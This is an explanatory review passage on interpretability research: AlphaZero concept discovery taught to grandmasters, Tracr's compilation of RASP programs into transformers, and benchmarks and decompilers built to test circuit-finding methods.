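In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), Lisa Schut of the University of Oxford and five researchers from the earlier chess study looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people do not, then tried to teach them to grandmasters. They taught the ideas through example positions, so they did not need to put them into words.

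They began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two late versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Ideas that decide such positions are probably ones that AlphaZero learned late. Unlike the first study, this one included the search. For each position, the team took the line of play that the search preferred and one or more inferior lines. They then looked for a direction in the network's activations, a vector $\mathbf{v}$ with few non-zero entries, that separates the two:

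$$\mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{z}^{+}_t \;\ge\; \mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{z}^{-}_t \quad \text{for every step } t .$$

Here $\mathbf{z}^{+}_t$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line and $\mathbf{z}^{-}_t$ those of an inferior line. If the inequality holds, then at every step the preferred line has at least as much of whatever $\mathbf{v}$ measures. For plans that avoid something, the team reversed the inequality. Other positions whose lines satisfy the same condition serve as examples of the concept.

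This procedure produces many vectors, and some of them describe familiar ideas or fit only one position. The team first filtered them by testing whether each concept could be taught to another network. For the student, they chose an earlier AlphaZero checkpoint that agreed with the final network's best move in fewer than a fifth of the concept's examples. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. For the remaining concepts, the student learned faster from the examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. Training on the examples also improved it more when it was tested on random positions, so they seem to have taught it something general as well as the particular concept.

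The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations on AlphaZero's games and on grandmasters' games, and extracted the main directions of variation from each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reproduced its vector more accurately than the human ones did, no matter how many directions were used. This removed another 27.1 per cent. The test is objective, but it measures how well a vector fits the positions that occur in human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them, so it could count an idea as novel when grandmasters understand it but rarely have occasion to play it.

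The method partly answers the objection to hand-written concepts, because nobody has to define the concepts in advance. But it requires a search that ranks good and bad lines of play, and a network that is reliably stronger than people. Both are available in chess, but not in many less clearly defined domains. Schut and colleagues suggested that their framework could apply to other systems but did not test it on any.

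### Four grandmasters

The human trial had three phases. Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles along with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The team divided the puzzles between the first and last phases at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

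| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. But the total gain was 11 correct answers, five of them from a player who had started with none. Each player worked on different concepts, so the results for any one concept come from one person and eight puzzles.

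The trial also had no control group. No grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero games or took the second test without studying, although the team had compared the student network with one trained on random positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledged that the first puzzles and their solutions may simply have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves. They thought this less likely for players who search for such moves routinely, and called the trial a proof of concept that a larger study would have to confirm.

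One of their examples shows how hard it is to say what the players learned. In an opening position, a grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen successfully several moves later. Schut and colleagues agreed that provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, but considered the way AlphaZero combined it with other ideas to be new. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterward.

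*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a 2024 post on the chess site Lichess, praised the study but doubted that much learning of concepts had taken place. Its author argued that grandmasters often know the relevant idea and see it in the position, but reject the move because they miss a critical reply later in the line. In the bishop example, the queen sacrifice wins with Black's pawn on h6 and loses with it on h7, and a player can establish this only by calculating. This explains the low scores before study well, but it explains the gains less well, since four strong professionals are unlikely to have become better at calculating over a few dozen puzzles. Priming could explain the gains. Testing a group that studied equally surprising AlphaZero moves from unrelated concepts would help to separate priming from learning.

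## Tracr: compiling programs into transformers to test interpretability methods

Researchers in the chess studies had to judge interpretations without knowing the network's algorithm. With Tracr, a researcher writes the algorithm as a RASP program, compiles it into a transformer, and can check an interpretability method's explanation of that transformer against the code. Lindner and colleagues compared the field's usual practice, which lacks such a check, to inventing a microscope lens without a familiar object to test it on.

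### From program to weights

Their main example is `frac_prevs`, a three-line program that computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. On the input "xacx" it works as follows:

| Program line | Result for "xacx" | Where the compiled model does this |
|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | 1, 0, 0, 1 | first MLP layer |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | each position picks itself and all earlier ones | attention pattern of a head in the second attention layer |
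| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | output of the same head |

Tracr compiles a program in six steps. It first traces the program into a graph that starts from `tokens` and `indices`, ends at the output, and has a node for each operation in between.

Second, Tracr works out which values each variable can take. The list is finite because the programmer fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length. For inputs of up to three tokens, for example, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. The programmer also chooses whether each variable is categorical or numerical. Tracr needs the list of values for categorical variables because it gives them a one-hot encoding, with one dimension for each possible value, set to 1 for the current value and 0 for the others. A numerical variable has a single dimension that holds the number itself.

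In the third step, Tracr translates each RASP node independently into an MLP or an attention head. The MLP for an elementwise operation acts as a lookup table for categorical inputs and as a piecewise linear approximation for numerical inputs.

Fourth, Tracr assigns these blocks to layers, placing the attention head after the MLP that computes `is_x`. Tracr's transformers always begin with an attention layer and end with an MLP layer. This program doesn't need that first attention layer or that last MLP layer, so both leave the residual stream unchanged.

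The fifth step lays out the residual stream. Each variable gets its own orthogonal subspace, a set of dimensions that no other variable uses at any layer. The stream is a running sum, so if two variables shared a dimension, a layer reading one would also pick up part of the other. Separate subspaces prevent this and let a researcher label every dimension. The stream for `frac_prevs` has 14 dimensions. The first twelve hold the input (tokens, positions and a constant 1), and the last two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

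Finally, Tracr converts this layout into weight matrices for a standard transformer without layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most transformers include.

The real input to the compiled model is [bos, x, a, c, x], where bos is a special beginning-of-sequence token. It is there because of a mismatch between RASP and attention. A RASP selector may pick no positions at all, but the attention weights of a real head always add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something. Tracr gives each position $j$ a score $s_{ij}$ of 1 if position $i$ selects it and 0 if not, and normally gives bos a score of ½. The attention weights are then

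$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{100\,s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{100\,s_{ik}}} .$$

The factor of 100 puts nearly all the weight on the tokens with the highest score. If a position selects three tokens, each receives a weight very close to 1/3 and bos receives almost none. If it selects nothing, bos has the highest score and receives nearly all the weight. In `frac_prevs` every position selects at least itself, so this default is never used.

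Tracr also uses bos for counting. To sort a list of distinct numbers, a program counts how many numbers are smaller than each one, which gives its place in the sorted list. For each number, an attention head attends to the $w$ smaller numbers and to bos, and reads 1 from bos and 0 from the rest. The average is $1/(1+w)$, from which an MLP recovers $w$. A second head then moves each number to its place.

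After adapting a few programs, Lindner and colleagues could compile solutions to all the tasks in the original RASP work. Some of Tracr's limits come from RASP, which is designed for tasks with one definite output sequence. A language model instead outputs probabilities for the next token, and parts of its circuits only raise or lower some of those probabilities.

### Compressing the residual stream

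Reserving separate dimensions for every variable is wasteful, and trained networks don't seem to do it. They appear to store more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Lindner and colleagues used compiled models to study how superposition might arise.

They froze all the compiled weights and added one trainable matrix $W$, which squeezes the stream from $D$ dimensions to a smaller number $d$. Every layer reads and writes through this same matrix. The team trained it to minimise

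$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{loss}\big(f(x), \hat{f}_W(x)\big) + \sum_i \big\lVert h_i(x) - \hat{h}_{W,i}(x)\big\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $f$ and $h_i$ are the final output and the output of layer $i$ in the compiled model, and $\hat{f}_W$ and $\hat{h}_{W,i}$ are those of the compressed one. The second term rewards the compressed model for matching the original at every layer as well as at the end.

For `frac_prevs`, the stream could shrink from 14 dimensions to six with essentially no loss of performance. With eight dimensions, the features that the program needs (the input token x, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`) mostly kept their own directions. The matrix discarded the dimensions for the other letters, which don't affect the answer. The position features overlapped, as earlier work on superposition would predict, because only one of them is active at a time. The directions for `is_x` and the token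 x also partly overlapped, presumably because they carry nearly the same information. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method that doesn't take the task into account, did not separate needed from unneeded features this way.

The compressed model for the sorting program sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled model, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable for each number's target position, which the compiled model stores as a one-hot category and the compressed model seems to store as a single number. The program therefore no longer described the compressed model exactly, even though only one matrix had changed and the training had rewarded agreement at every layer. They called this a setback for adding compression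 to the compiler, since the model's labels were no longer reliable ground truth.

### A first test with an automatic circuit finder

Lindner and colleagues suggested several uses for compiled models, including testing probes on representations that are already known. The first prominent test, however, was of ACDC, an algorithm that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). ACDC searches for a circuit, the part of a network that carries out a given task. It treats the network as a graph of components and works back from the output. At each component, it tests the incoming connections one at a time by replacing the activations they carry. It removes a connection if this changes the network's output by less than a set threshold.

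The team ran ACDC on two compiled models, `frac_prevs` and a program that reverses a list, whose true circuits have 10 and 15 connections. When ACDC replaced activations with zeros, it recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero. When it replaced them with activations from a different input, the team's preferred method, it did poorly on both. One weakness is that a connection may carry the same value on both inputs, so swapping it changes nothing and ACDC discards it. The team had already randomised the position information in the second input, because otherwise ACDC missed every component that depends only on position.

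Zeroing worked flawlessly on compiled models, but it isn't a safe choice for trained networks. Conmy and colleagues also studied a small language model that completes Python documentation. At the same threshold, zeroing left 177 connections while the other method left 98, and the larger circuit reproduced the model's output less well.

This supports the main criticism of Tracr. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) wrote in *INTERPBENCH* that most weights and activations in a compiled model are zero, that none of its features are in superposition, and that the model uses only a small part of its activations for the task. A researcher who tunes a method on such models may fit it to these peculiarities. Gupta and colleagues also argued that compression helps little because components that are entirely zero stay in the model.

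Lindner and colleagues had largely conceded the point. They warned that compiled models are easier to interpret than real ones, and described success on them as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". On this view, failure on a compiled model counts against a method more than success counts for it. But even failure may not show that a method is flawed. They also noted that a method might rely on properties that only trained models have, in which case it could fail on a compiled model and still work on a trained one.

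### InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues tried to get realistic weights without losing the known circuit. They first matched each component of a compiled model to a component of a new transformer. They then trained the new transformer, starting from random weights, to perform the same computation in the matching components. The new transformer also had extra attention heads with no counterpart in the compiled model, which should not contribute to the computation.

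Gupta and colleagues then train the new model by swapping activations between inputs. Suppose the main input to `frac_prevs` is "xacx" and the second input is "aacx". If the compiled model processes "xacx" but receives its `is_x` values from "aacx", its output changes from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 0, 0, 0, 1/4. The researchers make the same swap in the new model's matching MLP layer and penalize the model if its output differs from this altered output. This trains the layer to compute `is_x`. A second penalty, which they added to an existing method, applies when swapping the activations of a component outside the circuit changes the output. Without this penalty, components outside the circuit still influenced the output. A third penalizes wrong answers when they swap nothing.

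The resulting collection, InterpBench, has 86 models, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. The other implements a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found by hand in the language model GPT-2. The new models' weights are distributed much like those of ordinarily trained transformers. When the team removed the components that ACDC rejected, the new models' accuracy also changed more like that of ordinary models than the compiled models' accuracy did.

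InterpBench compared methods for finding circuits on 16 of its models. Earlier comparisons had left it unclear whether ACDC was better than Subnetwork Probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. On InterpBench, ACDC was clearly better ($p \approx 0.0004$). Edge attribution patching, a faster method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of each replacement, did badly in its basic form, but a refined version that uses integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

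This ranking may partly reflect how the team made the models. The team found very small gradients in these transformers, possibly because it had trained them until every swap gave the right result on the validation data. That would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage for a reason that may not apply to ordinary networks.

The ground truth is also less complete than in Tracr. When the team zeroed the activations of components outside the supposed circuits, the output changed. Gupta and colleagues said this might mean that the circuits are not entirely true, though many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. The training fixes which head or layer does each job but not how that component encodes its result, so a change like the one in the compressed sorting model could go unnoticed. InterpBench is better suited to testing methods that locate circuits than methods that explain how a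 variable is represented. Its models are tiny, and each performs only one task.

Extending the collection has proved difficult. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) needed more examples to train a neural network to recognise circuits across many models, so they applied the InterpBench training procedure to 30 further programs. Only eight produced usable transformers. One program failed to compile within the time limit, and 21 of the trained transformers did not reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs.

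Many of the existing models also had matching circuits. Of the 84 models they considered, Tan and colleagues left out one as defective and 48 because their circuits duplicated those of eight models they kept. Programs that do different things can share a circuit, so the duplicates may still be useful for other purposes. But if a method only locates circuits, a high average score across all the models could mostly reflect success on a few patterns.

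Two other studies from 2026 used the known answers to test different kinds of methods. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wanted to tell whether two networks use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. They wrote six RASP solutions to one task, checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, and used the InterpBench technique to make 100 varied models of each. Because they knew which algorithm each model used, they could calibrate their similarity measure, which averaged 0.43 among the four solutions based on sorting and 0.01 between those and the two based on counting.

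Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave language-model agents 84 InterpBench circuits and asked what each component does. The best agents chose the right role, from five broad options, for 79 per cent of components and correctly described 83 per cent of the tasks. Their written explanations of individual components were weaker, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. The strongest agents usually began with a hypothesis that fitted their observations, but went wrong when they designed and ran experiments to test it. These circuits are useful for such a test because an agent is unlikely to have read about them, whereas it might recall the published explanation of a famous circuit.

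### More programs and other compilers

Tests of this kind need many programs, and few people can write RASP. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) built *TracrBench*, a set of 121 checked RASP programs and their compiled transformers, and 59 of the programs went into InterpBench. They had hoped that language models could write the programs, but GPT-4 Turbo solved only 57 of 101 test problems (56 per cent) in RASP, against 96 per cent of the same problems in Python.

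That obstacle is probably gone. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write transformer weights directly, with no training. On 13 algorithmic tasks, including sorting and multiplication, all 26 runs with Claude Opus 5.5 produced a network that got all 2,000 new examples right. New sessions of the same model could rebuild each network from a description of at most 200 words, again with full accuracy. Mehta and colleagues wanted readable models for science and did not use them to test interpretability methods. Weights written this way may also be as unlike trained weights as Tracr's are, so the field now lacks realistic models with known circuits more than it lacks programs.

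Google DeepMind researchers built a second compiler with *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024), a language and compiler inspired by RASP and Tracr and designed to overcome two of their limits. ALTA programs can contain loops, because the compiled transformer applies the same layer repeatedly. ALTA also stores only the rules each MLP needs, whereas Tracr's lookup tables cover every combination of input values and can become very large. The team used ALTA mainly to study which algorithms transformers can express and learn.

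### From trained transformers back to programs

Compiled models show that a transformer can run a short RASP program, but not whether training ever produces such a transformer. Finding out requires recovering code from a trained model's weights. Early decompilers worked on models compiled by Tracr. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) decompiled small transformers that they had trained in the ordinary way.

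Huang and colleagues first rewrite the network as a program in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP whose selectors can spread attention unevenly, as real attention heads do. This translation is exact if layer normalisation behaves like a fixed linear operation, which was approximately true for most of the models they could decompile. But the resulting program is unreadable, because it needs separate variables for the many paths through the network. For one four-layer model that finds the most frequent letter in a string, the program had 16,201,616 lines. The researchers then remove every part that barely affects the output, and replace learned matrices with simple operations where they can. This shortened the four-layer model's program to three lines, which count the letters and output the most common one. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program gave the same answers as the network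 on at least 90 per cent of inputs.

The success of decompilation depended on whether the network had learned a general solution. The team trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. For eight algorithmic tasks, they obtained networks that handled the longer inputs, and these could be decompiled into short programs. For three other tasks, no network handled the longer inputs, and decompilation failed. The pattern was weaker for formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules), where decompilation worked for nine of the 14 networks that handled longer inputs and none of the three that didn't.

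Tracr's sorting program finds each number's place by counting the numbers smaller than it. The trained sorting network instead outputs the sorted list one number at a time, and at each step it searches for the smallest number larger than the last. The networks' different output formats may explain why their algorithms differ, but a researcher who had looked for Tracr's algorithm in the trained network would not have found it.

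This is good evidence that training can produce RASP-like algorithms, because the short programs come from the network's own weights and not just from its answers. However, the 90 per cent threshold allows a program to disagree with the network on up to a tenth of inputs. All the networks were small, and each had learned a single artificial task. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, though it might contain short programs for particular tasks, which they have not yet tested.
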